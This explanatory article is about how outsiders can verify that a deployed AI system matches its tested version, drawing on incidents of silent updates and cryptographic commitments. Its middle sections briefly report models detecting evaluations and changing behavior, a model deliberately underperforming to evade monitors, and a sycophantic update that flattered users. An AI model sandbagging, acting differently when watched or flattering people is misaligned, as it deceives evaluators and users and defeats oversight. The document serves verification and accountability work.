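# Binding a Deployed AI Model to Its Tested Behavior

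## What can differ between the model that was tested and the system that is deployed?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and publish the results. Regulators, business customers and researchers treat those results as evidence about the product that people use. The results apply to that product only if it is what the company tested and behaves in use as it did in testing. Outsiders usually cannot confirm either condition. Binding a deployed model to its tested behavior means giving evidence of both that someone who does not trust the company can check. The methods come from cryptography, secure hardware and clinical trials, where researchers register their plans before they see their results.

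### Models, systems and tests

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Training adjusts its *weights*, the numbers, often many billions, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A *snapshot* is a saved copy of the model at one moment. Developers save many during training, and they often train a finished model further for a special purpose. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, counts intermediate copies and further-trained versions as model weights too, so one product name can cover many different sets of weights.

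People rarely use a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Several parts of such a system can differ between testing and deployment. A *system prompt* is a standing instruction that the operator places before the user's message. A *safety filter* checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful material. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) notes that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API (the channel through which other companies' software calls a model) lacks this filter. A *router* decides which of several models handles a request. *Sampling settings* control how the system picks among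 the model's likely next words; the best known, temperature, sets how random the choice is. *Quantization* stores the model's weights at lower numerical precision, which makes the model cheaper to run and can change some of its answers.

A *pre-deployment evaluation* tests what a model can do, or what it refuses to do, before release. Developers publish the results in a *system card*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas, including hacking ability, the handling of harmful requests and alignment (whether the model acts as people intend). Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Except where noted, the results come from the final snapshots.

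The *evaluated snapshot* is the exact model version and settings on which the developer ran the published tests. The *served system* is everything that produces an answer for a user: weights, system prompt, filters, tools, routing and sampling settings.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple criterion for separating a model from the rest of the system, under which a component belongs to the model if it consists of trained parameters. This includes weights and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains later and attaches. It excludes system prompts, temperature settings and databases that the model consults. A filter counts as part of the model if it is a trained classifier, but not if it is a list of rules. The model also includes its architecture, the exact specification of the calculation, because weights alone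 cannot compute anything.

In the AlienChat dispute in China, a court distinguished between a model and the system built around it. Sun and colleagues recount that the court convicted the developers of a chat application over obscene output, placing the fault with them rather than the underlying model because components of their system had elicited the material. The simplest commitment for binding a model is a hash of its weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. This hash does not cover the prompt, the settings or a rule-based filter.

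### Three layers of change

A company can alter any of these parts after release. Abraham and Bucknall sort the changes into three layers: model, system and surface.

At the model layer, the weights can change through further training, quantization (rounding the weights to lower precision) or distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). Other companies can host OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. One host, Together AI, discloses that it serves the weights in a format called MXFP4, but another, Groq, does not disclose the precision it uses. A customer who reads test results for gpt-oss-120b and then buys access from Groq cannot tell whether the weights are rounded the same way as in the tested version.

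The system layer includes prompts, filters, retrieval, tools, routing and the amount of computation used for each answer. Adding a single sentence to a prompt can change how well a model performs. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, telling the model to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained about quality, the company ran a broader set of tests, and on one of them two models scored 3 percent lower with the instruction. Anthropic removed it after four days, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The change did not affect customers who called the same models through the API.

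The surface is where the user meets the system: a chat website, a phone app, an API. In its tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors. On claude.ai, the company's chat site, safety instructions in the system prompt improved matters. A business that calls the same model without those instructions should expect the less guarded behavior. (The layers overlap, clearly, since a prompt accounts for the difference between these two surfaces.)

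A *silent update* is a change at any layer that affects behavior and that the company does not publicly disclose. According to Abraham and Bucknall, current governance frameworks concentrate on the model layer, while many of the changes happen at the system layer. A focus on weights can miss differences in behavior. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so a hash of the weights would be the same for both. But Fable 5.1, which is open to the general public, blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted customers.

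Test scores have the same ambiguity. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model often refused when the evaluation company tested it, so the company let two other Claude models step in as fallbacks. On one benchmark, SRE Bench, the fallbacks assisted on 195 of 262 tasks. The score was 22.90 percent, or 10.69 percent if those tasks count as failures. The higher score describes a system of three models, while the lower one comes closer to describing Fable 5.1. A user cannot always see the switch between models. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes an outside test of the earlier Claude Fable 5 in which the system switched to another model partway through a task and recorded the switch in a log entry separate from the response.

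### Three ways a test result can mislead

Suppose a company called Larch releases a model called Tern, and a hospital buys access so that Tern can answer patients' questions between appointments. The hospital relies on the finding in Larch's system card that Tern refused 96 percent of requests for dangerous advice about drugs.

Tern may no longer be the model that Larch tested. In June, with demand rising, Larch rounds the weights to four bits and routes short questions to a smaller model, but changes neither the name nor the card. The card still accurately describes the spring version, which the hospital no longer uses. A real model's name can also cover more than one version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the comparison scores for older models may reflect later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch.

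*Artifact binding* addresses this failure by providing evidence that the served system is the same object as the evaluated snapshot. At the time of testing, Larch would publish a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights and settings without revealing them. It would then run Tern on hardware that signs a statement of which model and code are in use, which is known as attested inference. "Same object" has to be defined carefully, because developers often test only part of the system they serve. OpenAI ran many of its safety tests on Astra without the filters that surround it in service. The public therefore gets more protection than the scores reflect, but a binding still has to state what the company added.

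Suppose Larch serves exactly the model it tested. Before the tests, its safety team decided that Tern must refuse at least 95 percent of dangerous requests in each of five drug categories. Tern refused 98, 99, 98 and 97 percent in four of them, but 88 percent for opioids. The card gives the average, 96 percent, and omits the rule about categories. No hash or signed statement would expose this, because the hospital does receive the tested model. Clinical researchers call this practice *outcome switching*, which means reporting outcomes other than the registered ones without saying so. Their remedy is *pre-registration*, a time-stamped plan that names the outcomes and criteria before anyone knows the results. If Larch had registered its rule, a reader could have compared the plan with the card and seen that the opioid figure was missing.

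A log of corrections helps less. OpenAI keeps one at the top of the Astra card, and in an entry for September 9 it says it removed a plot comparing models on one measure, to reduce confusion. This openness lets readers see that something changed after publication, but they can't learn from the log what OpenAI had planned to report before it ran the tests.

Finally, Tern can act differently in the hospital even if the deployed system is the same as the tested one and the test report is accurate. Larch's testers sent single questions in English, while patients write over many weeks, some of them in Portuguese. One patient asks for a higher opioid dose in the fortieth message, after a long account of pain, and Tern refuses less often in that setting than it did in the tests.

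A bit of notation makes the reason plain. Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, writes a model as

$$P_\theta(d \mid c)$$

which is the probability of each output *d* given a context *c*, where θ stands for the weights and *c* for everything the model has in front of it: prompt, conversation so far, retrieved documents, results from tools. Artifact binding can fix θ, and it can fix the part of *c* that the operator writes. Users supply the rest. A test measures outputs for the contexts that the testers chose, and the same θ can give quite different outputs for others.

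Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which systems often perform impressively in controlled tests but worse in real conditions. Some models can also now tell an evaluation from ordinary use and change their behavior accordingly, according to AAP's press notice for that report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. Because those conditions were adversarial, the finding shows that the model can do this, but not how often, if ever, it would do so unprompted.

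*Behavior binding* means evidence that the served system acts in use as it did in the tests. It requires a *behavior specification*, a written statement of what the model should and should not do, precise enough to test. Larch would write down how Tern must respond when a patient asks for more than the prescribed dose, and someone would keep testing the live service against it. The specification has to state the test conditions as well as the passing score. OpenAI, for instance, built one of its main safety test sets from deliberately difficult conversations and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A lower error rate in everyday use would therefore not be evidence that the model had improved.

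### Who commits, who relies, and why a promise may not be enough

The developer usually makes the commitment, because it holds the weights during testing. Where another company hosts the model, the developer can commit to a set of weights, but only the host can show what its machines are running. Regulators, independent evaluators and businesses such as the hospital rely on the result, and patients rely on the hospital. Most of them will never see the weights. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies sometimes need to withhold information to protect trade secrets, so a useful commitment has to work without giving everyone access to the weights.

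A developer's promise that nothing has changed may be unreliable, because developers have incentives to change a system after testing and to skip retesting it. Every answer uses computation, so a company that quietly serves a cheaper version keeps the savings. Developers may also want faster responses. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits made the program look frozen to some users. It explained the change inside the product and reversed it in April after customers said they preferred the better answers. A less forthcoming company could have made the same change without a notice. Competition can also lead developers to cut back gradually on precautions, which Bengio and colleagues call a "race to the bottom", and repeating a full evaluation after every small change is an easy precaution to cut.

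Honest errors may be the most instructive case, because good faith doesn't prevent them. Later that March, Anthropic shipped a change meant to lower the cost of resuming idle Claude Code sessions by clearing old reasoning once. A bug cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed human and automated review and several kinds of tests. Anthropic's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users reported, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. If a customer had asked during that time whether the product still performed as tested, an employee might well have said yes in good faith. Published results can also contain honest errors. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 19 days after releasing the card, because it had misconfigured the original runs.

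A missing guarantee does not prove bad conduct, as Abraham and Bucknall say of the companies they scored. They also point out that the model name an API returns with each answer is only the provider's assertion. None of the nine developers they examined gave outsiders a way to trace an answer back to the published evaluation of the snapshot that produced it.

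## How often does the deployed system differ from the tested one?

Nobody outside the companies can say how often the deployed system differs from the tested one, because none of the developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined lets an outsider trace an answer back to the evaluated snapshot. The evidence includes their survey of what companies disclose and incidents that users noticed or companies admitted. Log-probability tracking, which monitors an API for small shifts in its output, has also found 37 suspected changes. The incidents are a biased sample, because a change that nobody notices leaves no public record, but they show which parts of a system tend to change and what evidence would have exposed the change.

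### What companies disclose

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosts, which are services that run models from several developers, such as Replicate and Amazon's Bedrock. They scored the developers on 29 questions about version names, changelogs, chat products, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring, and the hosts on four separate questions.

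A single rater scored nine developers using public documents, ordinary API access, and a rubric the authors had settled before scoring began. Each score is based on a quoted passage, and the evidence fills more than 270 rows. A co-author audited whether the passages justified the scores but did not rescore the developers, so nobody knows how closely two raters would have agreed. When all nine developers scored zero on a question, the authors looked for a counterexample before accepting the result.

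Some of the questions depend on the difference between a pinned version and an alias. A *pinned version* is a name that should always refer to the same snapshot, while an *alias* is one that the company can point at a newer model at any time.

| What the developer does | Developers (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned or dated names | 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Compares safety results across successive versions | 6 |
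| Documents a name that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias refers to | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 |
| Names the evaluated snapshot in its safety report | 1, in part |
| Ties its usage policy to a model version | 0 |
| Lets an outsider link an API answer to an evaluation | 0 |

The average score was 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8, though Meta's API was open only to a waiting list for parts of the study, which limited what the rater could check. The scores are low because the test reports are not connected to the products, even though most of these companies publish a good deal of testing.

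Anthropic is the only developer that names the snapshot it evaluated. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, each of its model identifiers has referred to a fixed snapshot, and according to the Claude Opus 4.7 system card, the evaluations used the final released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall give Anthropic only partial credit because some dangerous-capability results are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Those scores may therefore come from a model that customers cannot access.

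Eight of the nine developers keep a changelog, but these record launches and prices far more reliably than changes in an existing model's behavior. Only three or four developers document such changes (the paper gives both figures). Companies disclose even less about their chat products. Seven run both an API and a chatbot, and none of them discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

Even for GPT-5, one of the best-documented models in the sample, an auditor can't tell whether a model offered through the API produced the safety scores in OpenAI's forty-page system card. The card gives scores by category for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names for families of models, while the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card has no table matching the two sets of names. Even with one, the auditor would have to take OpenAI's word that the API was serving the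 tested system. The auditor also couldn't tell which revision of OpenAI's usage policy applied during the tests, because the policy covers the whole service and isn't tied to a model version.

These scores measure disclosure, so neither a high nor a low score shows how often a developer alters its model. Abraham and Bucknall could not see hidden prompts, internal routing or the weights of closed models, and they assessed each company only once.

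### Names that stay the same while the model changes

The most common kind of change is probably ordinary maintenance, in which a company replaces a model with a newer one under the same name. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat has been available without interruption since May 2024. Over nineteen months it went through ten releases, or about one every two months, all documented in public notes. A customer who tested it in the first month and never changed their code would have ended up using a quite different model. A test report that gives only the name "deepseek-chat" therefore does not identify which model was tested.

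A date in a model's name should mean that the model stays the same, and it usually does. In May 2025, however, Google redirected API requests for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, to the May 6 version. Developers protested in a forum thread called *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*. One had found the May name in the version field returned with an answer, and others reported that working prompts had broken. According to the thread, the team behind the Aider coding benchmark found a mistake in its published cost figures for the March model but could not rerun the test because the model was no longer available.

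Google had reserved the right to change preview models without notice. It had also mentioned the redirection when it launched the May version, according to the thread *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), so the change was less silent than the protest suggests. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, the developers reported sending identical queries to the March and May names on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, with randomness set as low as possible, and getting entirely different outputs. The same dated name therefore referred to one model on Vertex AI and another on the Gemini API. If Google had published a hash of the weights behind each name, anyone could have detected the substitution by comparing the hashes.

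By 2026 Google was redirecting requests for finished models, as well as previews, to newer versions. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on August 13. Eight weeks later, on October 8, it retired the model and began routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Google's API changelog. It did the same with Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose users now get 3.6. A hospital that evaluated 3.7 Flash in September would have been using 3.8 Flash in October, with no error message to prompt a new evaluation. Google disclosed the switch, and 3.8 Flash had been on sale for a month, so Google was neither deceptive nor careless, but the hospital's test results would still have been out of date.

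Turning the old name off is the safer way to retire a model. One developer in the 2025 dispute pointed out that an application that stops working gets fixed, while one that behaves differently can take hours to diagnose. Google itself did this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, shutting it down in June 2026 after more than three months' notice.

Some customers want a longer guarantee. GitHub (2026) now promises business users of Copilot, its programming assistant, that certain models will stay available for twelve months from launch, to give companies time for security and safety reviews. The first is OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, available until February 4, 2027. The promise covers only availability and gives customers no evidence that the prompt, filters and serving software around the model will stay as they were during the review.

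A cloud host can also keep offering a model after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until September 10.

Replicate has the strongest arrangement that Abraham and Bucknall found. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps older versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash on the day of the test and a customer can request that same hash a year later. No other company in the sample offers an equivalent, and Abraham and Bucknall reasonably take Replicate as proof that binding a name to a fixed version is practical in a commercial service. The arrangement prevents mix-ups, but the customer still depends on Replicate to run what the hash identifies, and a dishonest host could run something else.

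### A different model on the leaderboard

The incident closest to deceit took place before customers had the product. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, with weights anyone could download. But the version it had entered on LMArena, a site that ranks models by having people compare their answers and vote, had extra tuning for conversation. After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and said in a statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

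The two versions of Meta's Maverick model differed at the model layer, and the effect was visible. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the comparisons showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When LMArena added the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025).

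Meta has a weak defense. Its launch announcement, also on Willison's blog, attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", and the entry on LMArena had "Experimental" in its name. The site's rules did not expressly forbid customized versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. So Meta made no false statement about the score, but it put the score in a paragraph praising Maverick, where most readers would take it to describe the model Meta was releasing.

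Artifact binding would have caught this case more easily than any other here. If LMArena had required a hash of the weights it was ranking and checked that the ranked model matched it, anyone with the downloaded files could have hashed them and seen that they differed from the ranked model.

### Updates that passed their tests

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI made the change at the model layer by training the model further, in part on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor agreeable answers.

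OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, but some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the favorable results than to the testers' unease. It didn't announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

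User feedback and internal monitoring made the problem clear within two days. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In less than a week, ChatGPT had run the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a corrective prompt, and then the old weights again, all under the name "GPT-4o".

OpenAI has said the launch was the wrong call, and it seems to have been a lapse of judgment rather than an attempt to mislead. Users could have learned from a public log of hashes that the weights had changed, which they didn't know, but not that the new weights were worse. Detecting that would have required a behavior specification and a test of the model against it. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release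 test for it.

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software made Claude's answers worse. The model's weights were not involved. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the faults. Anthropic had published it by September 17, the date on its status notice *Model output quality* (2025).

On August 5, a routing error began sending 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to how traffic was balanced on August 29 made the problem far worse, and at its peak, during one hour on August 31, it affected 16 percent of requests. Users whose request reached a wrong server were likely to return to it with their next message, so some people had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. A configuration mistake on August 25 caused some servers to insert Thai or Chinese characters into English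 answers. New code for choosing the next word also exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions, which sometimes made the system discard the most probable word. An older workaround had hidden that fault until Anthropic's engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial on a small share of traffic. They missed the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users had been complaining since early August, and the company opened an investigation late in the month.

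A hash of the weights would have matched on all of those days. A signed record of the serving software would have shown what changed and when, but Anthropic had meant to deploy each change, so the record would have looked like routine maintenance. A *replay check*, in which someone reruns a sample of real queries on a trusted copy of the model and compares the answers, would have had a better chance of catching the error. If a rerun always exposed a misrouted request, a random sample of 20 requests from the worst hour would have had a 97 percent chance of catching at least one. In early August, when 0.8 percent of requests were misrouted, a sample of that size would have had only a 15 percent chance, and a checker would have needed about 370 requests for a 95 percent chance.

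In the same account, Anthropic says that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Nothing in these incidents contradicts that claim, but customers cannot check it.

Customers who investigate on their own learn little about whether a deployed model has changed. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 programming prompts through Claude's web interface, three to five times each. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next, which led them to suspect an unannounced infrastructure change. Chance explains the result about as well, because they couldn't control sampling settings through the web interface, and some identical prompts in the experiment passed in one run and failed in another.

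The Claude Code problems of spring 2026 resembled those of the previous summer. Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so the complaints looked like random variation at first. The reduction in default reasoning effort was different because Anthropic's tests had already shown slightly weaker results at the lower setting. A deliberate, tested and announced change is ordinary maintenance, even if customers dislike it, but any tests customers ran at the old default no longer apply.

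### Changes to prompts and routing

xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X, went wrong twice in 2025 because of its instructions. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone altered its system prompt without authorization, according to the xAI statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). For several hours Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, so users noticed at once. The edit violated xAI's policies, and the company promised controls to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. It had given much the same explanation for an incident in February, The Decoder (2025) noted. Whoever made the edit acted deliberately. The company's own failing was carelessness,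 and after February it had less excuse.

xAI also began to publish Grok's prompts, a decision that Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* covered. The next incident showed how little this guaranteed. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to other code brought a set of discarded instructions back into use, and Grok posted antisemitic material. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Only afterward did xAI run the experiments that traced the behavior to particular lines, which Willison (2025) quotes. One of them told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for that line and did not find it.

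xAI was updating the public copy by hand, so the published text and the text that Grok received could drift apart without anyone intending it. A hash of the weights would have been useless in both incidents. Attested inference could have helped if the hardware's signed statement covered the complete prompt, including anything that other code added to it. If xAI had also entered each statement in a *transparency log*, a public record that nobody can quietly edit, outsiders could have seen that the instructions had changed on May 14 and again on July 7.

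Routing caused a smaller dispute in February 2026. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5. A week later a subscriber noticed that it had become slower and felt different, turned on detailed logging, and found that gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 had answered instead. The subscriber posted the log entry in *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News thread. A safety measure probably caused the switch. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated classifiers check requests for signs of hacking and send suspicious ones to the less capable GPT-5.2. The classifiers sometimes flag legitimate work. At first, only a test version of one program told users when their requests were rerouted.

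OpenAI had a good reason for the rerouting and described it openly, so this was hardly deceit, but it should have had the notices ready in every program before it started. If each answer had come with a signed statement of which model produced it, the subscriber would have known immediately which model had responded. The subscriber learned this from an ordinary log, but only because OpenAI's software recorded the model's true name.

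## What does a cryptographic commitment to a model guarantee?

A published hash of the weights would have exposed only some of the changes companies made in 2025. How far outsiders can rely on such a hash depends partly on mathematics and partly on what the company chose to include in it.

A hash is one way to make a commitment. To commit, Larch takes some data *m*, such as Tern's weights or its system prompt, picks a random string *r*, computes *c* = Commit(*m*, *r*) and publishes *c*. To open the commitment later, Larch reveals *m* and *r*, and anyone can repeat the computation and compare the result with *c*.

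The *binding property* protects the reader. It guarantees that Larch cannot open *c* to two different pieces of data. Formally, for every efficient algorithm *A*,

$$\Pr\big[A \text{ outputs } (m,r,m',r') : m \neq m',\ \mathrm{Commit}(m,r)=\mathrm{Commit}(m',r')\big] \le \varepsilon(k)$$

Here *k* is the security level, for instance the length of *r* in bits, and ε(*k*) shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in *k*. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in *k*.

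The *hiding property* protects Larch, because it guarantees that *c* reveals nothing about *m* before the opening. Suppose an outsider knows that *c* contains either *m*₀ or *m*₁ and uses an efficient algorithm *D* to guess which. With *r* chosen at random,

$$\big|\Pr[D(\mathrm{Commit}(m_0,r))=1]-\Pr[D(\mathrm{Commit}(m_1,r))=1]\big| \le \varepsilon(k)$$

A scheme is perfectly binding if no second opening exists. It is perfectly hiding if commitments to *m*₀ and *m*₁ have exactly the same distribution, so that even an outsider with unlimited computing power could not tell which one was committed.

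No scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. Suppose Larch uses a perfectly hiding scheme to commit to *m*, producing the commitment *c*. For every other possible *m*′, there must be a random string that makes *c* a valid commitment to *m*′. Otherwise, an outsider with unlimited computing power could try every string, find that none works, and rule out *m*′. But with the same power, Larch could find a string that works and open *c* as *m*′. In a perfectly hiding scheme, therefore, binding holds only because the search takes too long.

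### Salted hashes

The most common construction is a salted hash:

$$c = H(m, r)$$

*H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of practically any length into 256 bits, and the random string *r* is the *salt*. Binding isn't perfect, because there are far more possible 140 GB files than 256-bit hashes, so some files must share a hash. To break the binding, Larch would have to find two such files, and no one has published two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

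The salt matters when outsiders can guess the data. Say Larch commits to Tern's temperature setting, which runs from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Without a salt, a competitor could hash all 21 possible values and see which one matches. With a secret 256-bit salt, the competitor would have to guess the salt too, which is infeasible. System prompts and refusal thresholds need the same protection, because people can often narrow them down to a short list.

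A salt adds little to a commitment to 140 GB of private weights, because nobody can guess them. It would matter if Larch had quietly built its product on an unmodified open model, because without a salt anyone could hash the public file and match it to the commitment. Publishers of openly released weights should leave the salt out so that users can check their own copy against the commitment.

Larch's choice of salt also determines whether outsiders can tell that the prompt has changed. A new salt for every release hides changes. If Larch instead reuses one secret salt, the published value changes exactly when the prompt does, and the text stays private. This is more useful for catching silent updates, but Larch would need a new salt after opening any of the commitments.

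The way the data and the salt are combined affects binding. If software simply joins them, Larch could commit to a refusal threshold of "95" with a salt beginning "27", and later claim a threshold of "9" with a salt beginning "527". A fixed-length salt removes this ambiguity.

### Pedersen commitments

Pedersen commitments are perfectly hiding. They use two public numbers, *g* and *h*, and arithmetic in which only the remainder after division by a prime *p* counts:

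$$c = g^m h^r \bmod p$$

A toy example uses *p* = 23, *g* = 4 and *h* = 9. To commit to *m* = 5 with *r* = 3, Larch computes 4⁵ mod 23 = 12 and 9³ mod 23 = 16. Their product is 192, so the commitment is *c* = 192 mod 23 = 8.

The powers of 4 take only eleven different values modulo 23 before they repeat, so *m* and *r* run from 0 to 10. Each possible *m* has exactly one *r* that produces 8:

| *m* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
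|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 |

Someone who sees only the 8 therefore learns nothing about *m*, however much computing power they have.

The same table shows how Larch could cheat. If it knows that 9 = 4⁸ modulo 23, it can write the commitment as a single power of 4, with exponent 5 + 8 × 3 = 29. Exponents repeat every eleven steps, so this equals 4⁷. Any pair for which *m* + 8*r* leaves 7 after division by 11 will open the commitment, and *m* = 6 with *r* = 7 is such a pair, since 6 + 56 = 62. (As a check, 4⁶ leaves 2, 9⁷ leaves 4, and their product is 8.)

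With numbers this small, anyone can find the exponent 8 by trial. With the very large numbers in real use, no one knows a practical way to find it on an ordinary computer, which is the *discrete logarithm problem*. Cheating is exactly as hard as that problem, because two different openings of one commitment reveal the exponent:

$$\frac{m-m'}{r'-r} = \frac{5-6}{7-3} = \frac{-1}{4} \equiv 8 \pmod{11}$$

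The scheme also needs a trustworthy source for *h*. If Larch chooses *h* itself, it can set *h* to a power of *g* and keep the exponent. A public procedure, such as deriving *h* from the hash of a well-known phrase, avoids this.

Multiplying two Pedersen commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents, which is not true of salted hashes. If Larch had committed to its number of failures in each of five drug categories, a reader could multiply the five commitments and check the published total against the product without learning the separate counts. Some proofs about committed weights rely on this kind of algebraic structure.

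A large quantum computer would break the binding property of Pedersen commitments, because Shor's algorithm solves the discrete logarithm problem efficiently. Larch could then open its old commitments to any value it liked, but the hiding property would survive, so its old secrets would stay secret. Salted hashes with 256-bit outputs should keep both properties, because the known quantum attacks on them still require far too much computation to be practical. Cryptographers also design lattice-based commitments to resist quantum computers, but these rest on less familiar assumptions than hashing does. A salted hash seems the better choice for a safety test record that a court might open in fifteen years.

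### Committing to a very large file

Checking any part of a weight file against a single hash of the whole file requires reading all of it. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models on secure hardware, uses the example of a 140 GB model. Software splits the file into 4 KB blocks, hashes each block, and then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single 32-byte hash, the root, remains. A change to any block changes the root.

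The file contains about 34.2 million blocks. Each round of pairing halves the number of hashes, so it takes 26 rounds to reach a single root hash, since 34.2 million lies between 2²⁵ and 2²⁶. To check one block, a verifier hashes it, combines the result with the neighboring hash, and repeats the combining step up to the root. This requires at most 26 neighboring hashes, or 832 bytes, instead of the full 140 GB file.

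Each node in a tree can hold more than two hashes. The Linux tool dm-verity, which Tinfoil's Modelwrap software uses to check weights as a server loads them, puts 128 in each node. By the same arithmetic, a block in the 140 GB file would have only four nodes above it. Tinfoil measured about 0.8 percent extra storage.

A hash tree lets an auditor spot-check a file. If one percent of the blocks differ from the committed version, a random sample of 300 blocks has a 95 percent chance of including at least one that differs. Spot checks are poor at finding small edits, which can still matter in a model. If only one block differs, the auditor would have to open 95 percent of the file to have the same chance of finding it.

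The same approach works for records of what a company's machines have done. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, describes a scheme in which network devices capture evidence of the workloads and the verifier receives only signed hashes of it. The verifier can later demand a random subset of the original records, which the company enters into a secure environment that discloses only what both sides agreed on beforehand. The company doesn't know in advance which records the verifier will pick, so it has to keep all of them accurate.

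### What a company has to commit to

A company can change anything it leaves out of a commitment without affecting the commitment. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on proving what a model computed, calls hashes of the weights and their scaling factors necessary but not sufficient. A registry of models would also have to authenticate the configuration, the preprocessing and the way the system picks words. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving answers from commercial APIs, lists more items, including hidden text the provider inserts, the rules for stopping an answer and the exact rounding of numbers. Everything on its list except the weights is small, so a company has little reason to omit any of it.

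| Part of the served system | What the commitment should fix |
|---|---|
| Weights | The exact files the server loads, including any adapters |
| Number format | Precision, scaling factors and rounding rules |
| Tokenizer | The rules that split text into the pieces a model reads |
| System prompt and chat template | The full text the model receives, including hidden insertions |
| Filters and router | Their rules, thresholds and, if trained, their own weights |
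| Tool definitions | Which tools the model can call, and their descriptions |
| Sampling rule | Temperature, other settings and the source of randomness |
| Serving software | Versions of the code and compiler |

A company may have good reasons to keep some of these parts secret. Publishing a filter's rules, for example, would help people evade them. Salted commitments let Larch fix each part separately and reveal only the ones a regulator asks about. Some inputs, such as web pages the model will read next month, can't go on the list.

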